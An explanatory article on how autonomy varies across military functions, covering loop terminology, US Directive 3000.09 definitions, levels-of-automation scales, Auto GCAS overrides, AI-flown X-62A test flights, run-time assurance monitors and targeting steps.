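# How Autonomy Differs Between Military Functions, and How Human Operators Take Back Control

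## Autonomy as a property of separate functions

Autonomy in a military system is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input once someone has started it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines it similarly and traces its first uses in guided weapons to the Second World War. The German Zaunkönig torpedo ran straight for 400 metres after launch, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew still had to find the ship and decide to attack it. The torpedo took over only one task, correcting its own course at the end of the run.

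Militaries have since automated many more tasks. Aircraft land by themselves, software marks vehicles in video footage, and ship defences fire at incoming missiles when a crew would react too slowly. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with such defensive weapons in service or in development. In Ukraine, drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Most of these drones still depend on a radio link to a pilot, and CSIS counts three to six people involved in each strike by a small drone.

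Autonomy is better described for each function of a military machine than for the machine as a whole. A function is one task within a system, such as navigating, identifying an object or releasing a weapon. The same drone may fly itself, recognise tanks with moderate reliability and wait for a person before it fires, so calling the whole drone autonomous or not autonomous describes it poorly. Governments, officers, engineers and campaigners argue about how much control people should keep over such machines, but they rarely use the same words for it, and many of them apply the label to whole machines.

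### Sensing, deciding and acting

Engineers often describe an autonomous machine as repeating a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has set, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again. An aircraft's autopilot does the same with altitude and heading, many times a second. A machine performs a function autonomously if it runs the whole cycle without a person. If a person has to supply one of the steps, the machine performs only part of the function, however complex that part is.

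A military system runs many of these cycles at once, and people take part at different points in them. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. A computer detects the aircraft, typically by radar, and works out what it probably is. The pilot decides whether to attack based on data about the aircraft's height, speed and radio identification signals, and a general grasp of the situation. One type of missile then flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and looks for targets that fit its parameters, and the pilot cannot call it back. In this case, machines do almost all the sensing, the pilot decides whether to attack, and a machine carries out the attack. Whether the system is autonomous therefore depends on which of these tasks is meant.

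Scharre and Horowitz call it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. They give the example of a self-driving car, which drives from one place to another while a person still chooses the destination and perhaps the route. The Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, takes a similar view in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It describes autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing. The board objected to treating a vehicle's autonomy as separate from the people who work with it.

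Labels for whole machines also cause disagreements that are hard to settle. Russia's V2U, a current example, is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in an American law and policy journal, cites reports that the V2U can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS maintains that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has only come closest, although the same analysis calls the V2U "fully autonomous". The two accounts may differ over the facts, since neither offers test data, or over what a drone must do to earn the label. CSIS requires a drone to plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike it. Just Security's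 list is shorter. Describing the V2U function by function would show which of these differences is real.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for human control describe where a person stands relative to the cycle, or loop. A person is *in the loop* when the machine waits for human approval before each action. A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person supervises and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* when nobody can approve or stop the action once the machine has started.

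Scharre and Horowitz apply the terms to one pair of functions, selecting and engaging specific targets, where engaging means using a weapon against a target. Guided missiles and bombs keep a person in the loop, because someone has already chosen the target. The ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot air defences put a person on the loop in their automatic modes. The weapon selects and attacks incoming threats by rules people wrote beforehand, and the crew can halt it. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars, leaves the person out of the loop. Whoever launches a Harpy knows what class of target it will attack, but not which radar.

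These terms are useful but much less precise than they sound. "On the loop" covers both a supervisor with a minute to think and one with no time at all, and Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew of a fast defensive weapon may only be able to prevent the next wrong shot. Sources also differ on where supervision ends. The Defense Science Board insisted that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". For a Harpy in flight, this is true only if choosing when and where to launch it counts as supervision.

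Pentagon usage has added to the confusion over the phrase "human in the loop", which can mean approving each shot, starting the machine, or taking part in the most important decisions. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg News saw the doctrine and described it in a report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", and it anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. Under that wording, a crew that switches a Patriot battery to automatic could claim to be in the loop because a human initiated an action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions are critical.

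### What US policy counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, bases its categories on who selects the target, and its glossary has no loop terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the earlier version never used the phrase "human in the loop" and did not require one.

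The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive keeps the definition from its first version, issued in 2012. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

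Under the last definition, a weapon is semi-autonomous so long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select targets. The weapon may perform every other function by itself, including finding potential targets, tracking and identifying them, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and steering itself in for the final approach.

Just Security roughly matches the two vocabularies, pairing "in the loop" with "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" with "operator-supervised". This is adequate as a first orientation, but the match doesn't hold in several places.

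The homing missile from the fighter pilot's case is semi-autonomous under the directive, which expressly includes "fire and forget" weapons that find their target after launch, provided the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in front of the seeker when it switches on. The pilot is in the loop for the choice of target but out of it for everything the missile does afterwards. The term "semi-autonomous" therefore covers a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, although it sounds like an intermediate degree of supervision.

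The categories are also nested, with operator-supervised weapons a subset of autonomous weapons in the Department of Defense glossary, whereas "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are alternatives. A Patriot battery in automatic mode and a Harpy therefore both count as autonomous weapons, even though a crew can stop only the Patriot. The directive leaves out mines, unarmed platforms and cyber weapons, so a landmine is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous in its terms, although it is about as far out of the loop as a weapon can be.

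The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what people intend it to do, so a weapon may meet both definitions. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can run a whole mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that what could be an autonomous weapon reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review for autonomous weapons only if it has no mode in which anyone intends it to work autonomously. Classification still depends on a declared intention, which an order or a change of settings could alter without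 any physical change to the drone.

The term "specific target group" is also difficult to apply. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla, and it excludes general classes, such as one model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected or selecting targets themselves, because the definition sets no limit of time or distance.

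CSIS focuses instead on the word "system". It argues that the directive's test is functional, so software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones could meet it as well as a munition could. People tend to read the definition as covering only the flying weapon itself, and CSIS wants the next version to cover the software explicitly. That version should come soon, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text has yet come to light.

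### Three independent dimensions

This confusion arises partly because people use "autonomy" to mean several different ideas. Scharre and Horowitz separate three of these ideas and treat each as a dimension along which a machine can vary.

The loop terms describe one dimension of autonomy, the relationship between person and machine. This relationship is about authority, meaning whether a person must approve the machine's actions, may stop them, or can do neither.

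A machine's complexity, or sophistication, is how elaborate its own sensing and decision-making are. Writers often use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, as in a toaster or a tripwire, and "automated" for more elaborate rule-based systems, such as a programmable thermostat. Some reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict from reading their code. Scharre and Horowitz admit that these words have no clear boundaries and that two people may well classify the same machine differently.

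The type of decision concerns what the machine decides and what happens if it goes wrong. A toaster and a landmine both use a very simple switch and run without supervision once someone has set them, but they differ in the type of decision because the mine's switch kills people.

A landmine and an airliner's autopilot show that these dimensions are separate. The mine is about as simple as a machine can be. It decides only whether, for example, the pressure on it exceeds a threshold, but that decision is lethal and nobody supervises it. The autopilot belongs to a far more complex machine, since modern airliners offer a high degree of automation in every phase of flight, yet two pilots sit next to it and can switch it off. Neither case could exist if autonomy were a single scale running from simple, closely supervised machines to complex, unsupervised ones.

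Two cases are not quite enough to show that these dimensions vary independently, because they would also fit an opposite rule, that people supervise complex machines and leave simple ones alone. A thermostat that learns a household's habits breaks this rule, since it is complex by domestic standards and nobody watches it. So does the Harpy, which carries sensors and software and flies without supervision. Comparing these two with the Patriot battery, which is complex, supervised and lethal, and the toaster, which is simple, unsupervised and harmless, shows that each dimension can vary while the others stay the same.

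These dimensions are independent in concept, but militaries tie them together in practice. Just Security observes that policies which keep a person in charge often stem from remaining technical weaknesses, such as unexpected interactions with the environment, hacking and unintended engagements. A commander who distrusts the recognition software will want to approve each shot, and may loosen that control as the software improves. But a person still has to decide how much authority to give the software, and can give it more than its performance justifies.

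A machine can also have the authority to override a person. Some military aircraft carry a system that takes control when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. Terms such as "human in the loop" describe this case poorly, because the machine is supervising the pilot.

### Four stages and ten levels

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, offers a finer instrument. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), divided the work of any system into four stages, which correspond to steps in human information processing:

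- information acquisition, in which the system gathers and registers data;
- information analysis, in which it combines the data and draws inferences from them;
- decision and action selection, in which it chooses among alternatives;
- action implementation, in which it carries out the choice.

The model is essentially the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, with sensing split into acquisition and analysis. This split is useful for military systems because collecting radar returns and working out that they come from a hostile aircraft are very different jobs. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a profile across the four stages rather than a single level of automation. In the fighter pilot's engagement, automation is high for acquisition, analysis and implementation, but low for decision.

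For the degree of automation, Parasuraman and his co-authors adapted a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. It applies most directly to the choice of an action. In paraphrase, except where quotation marks show the original wording, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
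2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It "executes that suggestion if the human approves".
6. It "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
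10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for weapons. At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator consents, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. If the operator is distracted or the screen has frozen, a level 6 machine will therefore go ahead with an action that a level 5 machine would not take.

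The scale also doesn't cover whether anyone can stop an action that has already begun. From level 7 upwards, it grades what the machine tells the person. A system whose supervisor has a working stop button and one whose supervisor has none could both be at level 7, though the loop terms at least distinguish them.

### Why the Defense Science Board gave up on levels

Many more scales of this kind followed, and the Pentagon paid for many studies that tried to define levels of autonomy for military vehicles. The Defense Science Board reviewed many of these studies for its 2012 report, found them "not particularly helpful" to designers, and recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating how to define the levels.

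Its main objection was that a single level cannot describe how a whole vehicle operates from take-off to landing. Several functions run at the same time, some with a person in the loop and others without, so a system can be at more than one level at once. The division of labour also changes during the mission, depending on the complexity of the surroundings and the speed of response required, and it differs between the operator of one vehicle, the leader of a section and the commander of the mission.

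The board also thought that the scales did practical harm by directing attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Programmes then aimed for higher levels, and delivered particular automatic functions when they should have delivered a capability that held up under stress. The board linked current design methods to brittle systems, which perform well in expected conditions but fail when conditions change. It said that more autonomous platforms had new ways to fail, and that the results included deaths by friendly fire.

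The board proposed replacing levels with three questions about each system: which mental tasks fall to the computer and which to a person at each rank, how that allocation changes over the phases of a mission, and what trade-offs the design makes. For example, the board noted that a system tuned for the best result in familiar situations becomes more precise but more brittle, while one designed to save planning effort may get locked into a wrong plan. This framework is harder to use than a number and, by design, produces no ranking.

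How much of the criticism applies to the ten-level scale depends on how people use it. The board criticized the practice of grading vehicles, but Parasuraman and his co-authors had already moved away from a single grade by giving each of the four stages its own level. Two of the board's complaints still apply to their approach. Its levels are discrete steps, whereas the board regarded autonomy as a continuum, and a profile drawn for one phase of a mission may be wrong for the next.

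Despite these limits, the scale remains useful for narrow purposes. It can describe one function at one moment more exactly than the loop terms can, and it distinguishes the power to veto an action from being notified afterward. An experimenter can hold a task constant, move one stage from level 5 to level 6 and measure how people perform. A buyer can write "consent" into a requirement and know what to test. The scale cannot measure danger, because level 10 is unremarkable in a circuit that monitors engine temperature, while level 5 may be far too permissive for some weapons.

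### One drone, five functions

The table below applies the three dimensions to a hypothetical armed drone, with a mix of functions similar to what published sources describe. The drone flies with a working radio link, and an operator watches its video.

| Function | Relationship between person and machine | Complexity of the machine | Decision handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | On the loop: the drone follows a route between points that the operator set, and the operator can redirect it | Moderate: it combines several sensors and adjusts its path | How to get from one point to the next; an error may cost the aircraft or endanger people below |
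| Self-monitoring | On the loop: software checks battery, engine and radio link, and reports faults | Low: it compares readings with fixed limits | Whether to raise an alarm; an error does harm indirectly |
| Object recognition | In the loop: the software suggests labels, and the operator accepts or rejects them | High: it learned from large sets of images, and its reliability is only moderate | What an object probably is; an error is grave if the operator accepts it |
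| Target selection | The operator performs this function | Low: the software displays candidates and no more | None |
| Weapon release | In the loop: the weapon stays locked until the operator consents | Low: it checks for a valid command | None, apart from carrying out the command; an error may kill |

A function's entry in one column does not predict its entry in another. Recognition is the most complex function, but its role is only advisory. Weapon release has the gravest consequences and uses some of the simplest machinery. A landmine is similar in both respects, but it detonates without a human decision, while this drone cannot release its weapon until a person allows it. Giving the drone one overall grade would mean averaging this simple release mechanism with a moderately sophisticated navigation system.

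The drone is semi-autonomous under the Department of Defense definitions solely because of its entry in the target selection row. Doubling the accuracy of its recognition software or letting it plan its whole route would not change the category. Nor would moving weapon release from consent to veto, so that the drone fired at a selected target unless the operator forbade it, because the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to time its shots. If target selection moved to veto, however, the drone would become an autonomous weapon under operator supervision, with hardly any change to its hardware.

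The boundary between recognition and selection is the weak spot in this arrangement. The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and it allows the machine to identify potential targets and point them out. If the software shows the operator a single candidate and the operator approves it within a second, then formally the machine has recognised the target and the operator has selected it. Whether the operator used their own judgment depends on what else they could see and how much time they had, and neither the category nor the table records that.

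The table also describes the system at only one moment. If the radio link fails, the operator can no longer supervise navigation or send consent to the weapon, so two rows change even though the software is the same. Ukraine planned for such a loss in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and each drone could then adjust its flight path after losing the signal, pick out and rank targets with its own camera software, and detonate on impact.

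## Movement, navigation and self-monitoring

Militaries have automated movement more often than any other function. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, surveyed 381 military systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Of the 336 that could move, 277 could direct at least some of their own motion. Software supported targeting in at least 154 systems, and only 42 managed any part of their own condition, such as fuel or faults. The survey is nine years old, and Boulanin and Verbruggen do not claim it is complete, so its ranking is more reliable than its exact numbers.

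These counts show how common a function is, but not how sophisticated it is. Many of the 277 machines do little more than follow a list of coordinates, and how well that works depends largely on where they travel.

### Why the air is easier than the ground

An aircraft at cruising height has few obstacles to avoid. Boulanin and Verbruggen think a programmed route and simple collision avoidance may in theory be enough for long journeys by air or sea without human help. On land, terrain and obstacles vary, and the vehicle meets people and other machines whose behaviour it cannot predict.

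Maps are also a bigger problem for autonomous ground vehicles than for aircraft. An aircraft mainly needs to know the height of the ground, which rarely changes. A ground vehicle needs to know about ditches, fences and parked lorries, and a night of shelling can make its map wrong. It could instead interpret camera images as it drives, but Boulanin and Verbruggen judged the vision software of 2017 too weak for that. Most ground vehicles could therefore drive themselves only in familiar areas that changed little, which suited them to carrying supplies or patrolling a perimeter, as the Israeli Amstaff does. Vision software has improved since then, so newer vehicles may well do better.

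Stopping, however, is easier for a ground vehicle than for an aircraft or a ship. If its software cannot interpret what is ahead, the vehicle can brake and wait for a person. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its software must always have another manoeuvre available. A ship needs some distance to slow down, and then it drifts. Being able to stop makes ground vehicles safer to test, but it doesn't make them much more useful in war, because a supply vehicle that stops at every unclear shadow arrives late and is an easy target if it stops under fire.

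### Routes, landings and satellite signals

The most common form of self-navigation is waypoint following. An operator enters a series of coordinates, and the machine steers towards the first, corrects for wind or current, and turns to the next when it gets close. Boulanin and Verbruggen doubt that this counts as true autonomy. Some newer aircraft, such as the US Navy's MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone, can plan the route themselves, but a person still sets the speed, altitude and objective. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) described most of the service's drones as primarily under manual control, with pilots on the ground directing them from waypoint to waypoint or through flight management computers.

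Automatic take-off and landing also follow strict rules written in advance, but machines reportedly do both more precisely and reliably than people. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a study of drone accidents that found fewer when software handled take-off and landing than when a remote pilot did. A simple program can do these tasks very well because the runway is known and landings vary little. The same capability lets a drone return to base or make an emergency landing when it loses its radio link.

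To avoid obstacles, a machine uses a sensor to detect objects near its planned path, and its software makes it change course or stop. This works best with stationary objects. The machine must predict where moving objects will be, which is one reason a city street is much harder to navigate than open sky.

Most self-navigating systems in the 2017 survey relied on the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS). An enemy can jam GPS by drowning out its signals, or spoof it by sending false ones. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that, except for missiles and guided munitions, militaries intended these systems to navigate by themselves only where no opponent was trying to disrupt their guidance. Spoofing is particularly dangerous for an unsupervised machine because its instruments may show nothing wrong while it flies off course.

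Each way of navigating without satellites has a weakness. Inertial sensors measure every acceleration and turn since the last known position, and their small errors add up. A system can also compare camera or radar images of the ground below with stored images, but only if the landscape has distinctive features and hasn't changed much. In 2017, the newest systems were already starting to include protection against jamming and alternatives to GPS.

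### Faults and power

A machine that travels alone also has to notice when something goes wrong with it. Engineers call this health management, and it mostly consists of simple checks against fixed limits, like those of the hypothetical armed drone above. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that existing systems seemed able to detect only very basic problems. The SW-4, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, could recognise engine failure, loss of its data link and a dangerous descent through its own rotor wash. Manufacturers may leave such functions out of their brochures, so the count of 42 systems that have them is probably too low.

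The difficulty of power management also depends on the surroundings. Even a cheap household robot can return to a fixed charging station. Refuelling in flight requires holding position next to another moving aircraft, and by 2017 only advanced demonstrators such as Northrop Grumman's X-47B had done it. Self-repair was still experimental. One approach is to build robots from identical modules, so that a robot can eject a broken module and replace it with a spare.

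In all 42 systems, people remotely controlled or supervised the machine, and the software mainly saved work for operators and maintenance crews. Health management therefore raises few questions of authority when the software only reports what it detects. It raises more when the software can also act, particularly if the problem it detects is an incapacitated pilot.

### A machine that takes control from the pilot

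The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the system mentioned earlier that takes over from a disoriented pilot. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), crashes of working aircraft into the ground cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost all sense of which way is up, or concentrated too long on something else.

Engineers put six different warning systems on the F-16 before Auto GCAS, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, one of the programme's managers told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the alarms, and conscious pilots got so many early alarms that they ignored them or switched them off.

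Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's own magazine, describes how Auto GCAS works instead:

1. The software predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude.
2. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain stored on board.
3. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act and otherwise waits.
4. If the pilot does nothing, it takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity (5 G).
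5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The third step was the hardest to get right, because the system has to act late enough not to interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose, but early enough to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe how the developers found the right moment. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The developers then measured the time between the moment after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest recovery would just clear the ground. They called this interval the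 nuisance budget. Earlier designs had measured the margin as height above the ground, but the same height gives a diving aircraft much less time to recover than a slow one.

How long the system can wait also depends on how hard the aircraft can pull up. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) considered a version for light civil aircraft. Certified autopilots generally command less than 2 G, so a straight climb has to start earlier than in a fighter. Early flight tests suggested that choosing from several escape paths could partly make up for this.

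Auto GCAS follows three rules, in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots who find the system intrusive can switch it off, and they then lose its protection. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the software does nothing when it cannot confirm that a danger is real or that its action would help.

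### How many pilots it has saved

Auto GCAS worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted it because of accident data that proved unreliable. According to Shapiro, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, began reviewing those data in 2003 and found that they didn't include flying hours, so nobody could have calculated accident rates from them. With the hours added, most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft turned out to result from pilots reacting too slowly or not at all. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, and F-16s have used it since 2014.

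In one case, a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 G, and his F-16 fell from more than three miles up to below 4,400 feet. His instructor called "recover" over the radio, to no effect. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft automatically rolled upright and climbed.

The totals vary with the date and the source. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, from the company that helped develop it, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. For the F-22, a stealth fighter with a different version of the system, sources disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, but Lockheed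 Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert, and the disoriented pilot pulled up without further help. Calling this a save requires a judgement about what he would have done without the alert. The student's case requires little such judgement, because he was unconscious.

A better measure is how many protected aircraft still crash this way. The VAIL Project says there have been no such accidents with the F-16 version. That record covers only the F-16s that have the system, which were roughly two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s in 2022, according to Popular Science.

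The system's dependence on navigation data also limits it. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V without a working Auto GCAS crashed off the island's east coast. Its navigation system had malfunctioned, and the pilot followed another aircraft by eye, lost it in cloud and became disoriented. Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash* reports that investigators from Taiwan's government watchdog urged faster work on Auto GCAS, but noted that it would not have directly addressed a navigation failure. Engineers designed the system to protect disoriented pilots, but it may be of little help without accurate data on the aircraft's position. Taiwan's air force plans to equip its whole F-16V fleet before the end of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *F-16 collision avoidance system to go fully operational in 2028* (2026).

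Avoiding other aircraft is harder still, because no stored map can show where they are. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* describes a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. The system passed flight tests in 2017, but for general use it needed a fast, encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions, and no suitable link was available.

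### How the pilot can override it

The first test team let pilots override the automatic recovery system, as pilots wanted. According to an account from NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, the team changed its mind because overriding the system for just 0.3 seconds in a steep recovery could make the aircraft lose hundreds more feet of height. The team then locked pilots out of roll and yaw during recoveries, so they could not bank the aircraft or swing its nose sideways. Pilots could still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits, and could always deactivate the system with a paddle switch at the base of the control stick.

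This arrangement stops the pilot from making small corrections, which a disoriented pilot is likely to get wrong, but lets the pilot turn the system off with one deliberate action. It does not help a pilot who presses the switch because of a false sense of which way is up. LeClair and colleagues still consider a manual disconnect necessary, because any such system could activate wrongly and cause the danger it is meant to prevent.

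Pilots can also see a recovery coming, because two arrows on their display move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act. The test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said the arrows helped them anticipate a recovery. The researchers also saw a risk that a pilot who trusts the system too much might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before. Their evidence came from 15 test pilots, who knew the system far better than an ordinary squadron would.

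Some automated systems keep control for longer than Auto GCAS does. Garmin's Autoland, a civil system, flies the aircraft all the way to a runway. The aviation magazine AIN (2026) reports its first emergency use in service, on 20 December, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they chose to leave the system engaged until the aircraft had landed. Like Auto GCAS, Autoland took control without the pilots' approval but allowed them to take it back.

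### The X-62A flights

Auto GCAS controls an aircraft for a few seconds by fixed rules, whereas AI agents trained to fly through machine learning have controlled the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 used for research. The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), and fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the programme with the Air Force.

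Two pilots sat in the X-62A, monitored its systems and switched between AI agents, but never had to take over flying. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never used the safety switch during the dogfights. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the aircraft while AI agents manoeuvred against a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

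These flights are better evidence of safe testing than of skill in combat, since officials would not reveal how often the X-62A won. The sample is small even for judging safety. If every flight had the same independent chance of needing a takeover, 21 flights without one would be compatible with a chance as high as about 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. The teams also kept changing the agents, so results from one don't automatically apply to the next. Agents learn largely in simulation, and DARPA (2023) reported that the first real flights differed in some respects from the simulated ones.

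The X-62A's safety equipment made these changes possible. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that a "safety trip" system let engineers fly an agent, revise it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. They did not have to prove each version safe in every situation first, because the system would disconnect the agent if it went wrong.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers call the general method run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 tutorial, describes it as a separate filter between the main controller and the machine. The filter monitors the machine's state and intervenes when the controller is about to break a safety limit. The main controller may be a neural network too complex for anyone to verify, so engineers can concentrate their proof of safety on the filter.

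Suppose an aircraft has to stay above 1,000 metres and a learned controller puts it into a dive. One kind of safety filter, known as Simplex, switches to a simple backup controller while there is still enough height to level out. Another kind leaves the learned controller connected and adjusts its commands. At each moment, it sends the command closest to the controller's own that keeps the aircraft within its limits. Switching is easier to understand. Adjusting the commands disturbs the learned controller less but relies on an accurate model of how the aircraft responds.

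Auto GCAS works like the first kind, but with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. Software can also act as both the controller and the monitor. In 53 flights of a light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues tested a ground avoidance system that NASA had built on run-time assurance. It avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests revealed critical deficiencies in the software, so a safety monitor can itself be unreliable.

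The method also works only for limits that engineers can express in terms of what the machine measures, such as height, speed and distance. It does not work for a rule against attacking civilians unless other software can first recognise civilians, and that software may be as hard to verify as the controller.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force wants to apply what it learned from the X-62A to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024, it expected to field more than a thousand of them over the following decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025, respectively. Anduril said that from the first flight on, no one steered its aircraft by stick and throttle.

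The manufacturer's claim is about flying a planned mission, which large drones have done for years, and is not evidence that the aircraft can manoeuvre in combat by itself. Learned software has flown combat manoeuvres in tests on the X-62A, but always with a safety pilot in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to disengage the AI, so automatic monitors on the aircraft and a supervisor connected by radio have to do it.

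## Finding, selecting and engaging targets

An aircraft that can fly itself still needs a target, and attacking that target involves several separate functions. Machines have performed some of these functions well for decades but still perform others badly.

### The steps of an attack

After a radar or camera detects an object, people and machines have to make several decisions before a weapon hits it. The names for these steps vary, and some weapons combine two or three of them.

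| Step | Question | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is something there? | Mostly simple: an echo, a sound or a patch of heat stands out from the background |
| Tracking | Where is it, and where is it going? | Very good in open sky, weaker among trees and buildings |
| Classification | What kind of object is it? | Simple if speed and path are enough, complex if the machine has to interpret an image |
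| Identification | Which object is it, and whose? | Weak, and often dependent on information from elsewhere |
| Selection | Should this object be attacked? | Either none or a short rule |
| Prioritisation | Which target comes first? | A ranking by fixed criteria, such as time until impact |
| Weapon release | Fire now? | Simple: it checks for a command or a condition |

Machines outperform people most clearly at tracking. Russia's S-400 air defence system can reportedly follow more than 300 objects at once and fire at 36 of them, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

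Target selection determines whether a weapon counts as autonomous under US policy, but it needs hardly any software of its own. A machine that can already classify objects as radars needs only one more rule to select them as targets: attack any radar in this area. How well it selects targets depends almost entirely on the earlier classification and identification. A crude weapon can therefore select its own targets even when a more sophisticated one leaves that to a person.

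In 50 of the 154 systems with targeting software in the 2017 survey, the software helped an operator, who decided whether to attack. Another 31, mostly air defences, also helped operators, but Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether they could attack by themselves. A further 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement. The remaining 24 were almost all unarmed, such as surveillance drones that pass targets to weapons. These numbers are out of date, since the survey predates most of the drones used in Ukraine.

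### From signatures to learned images

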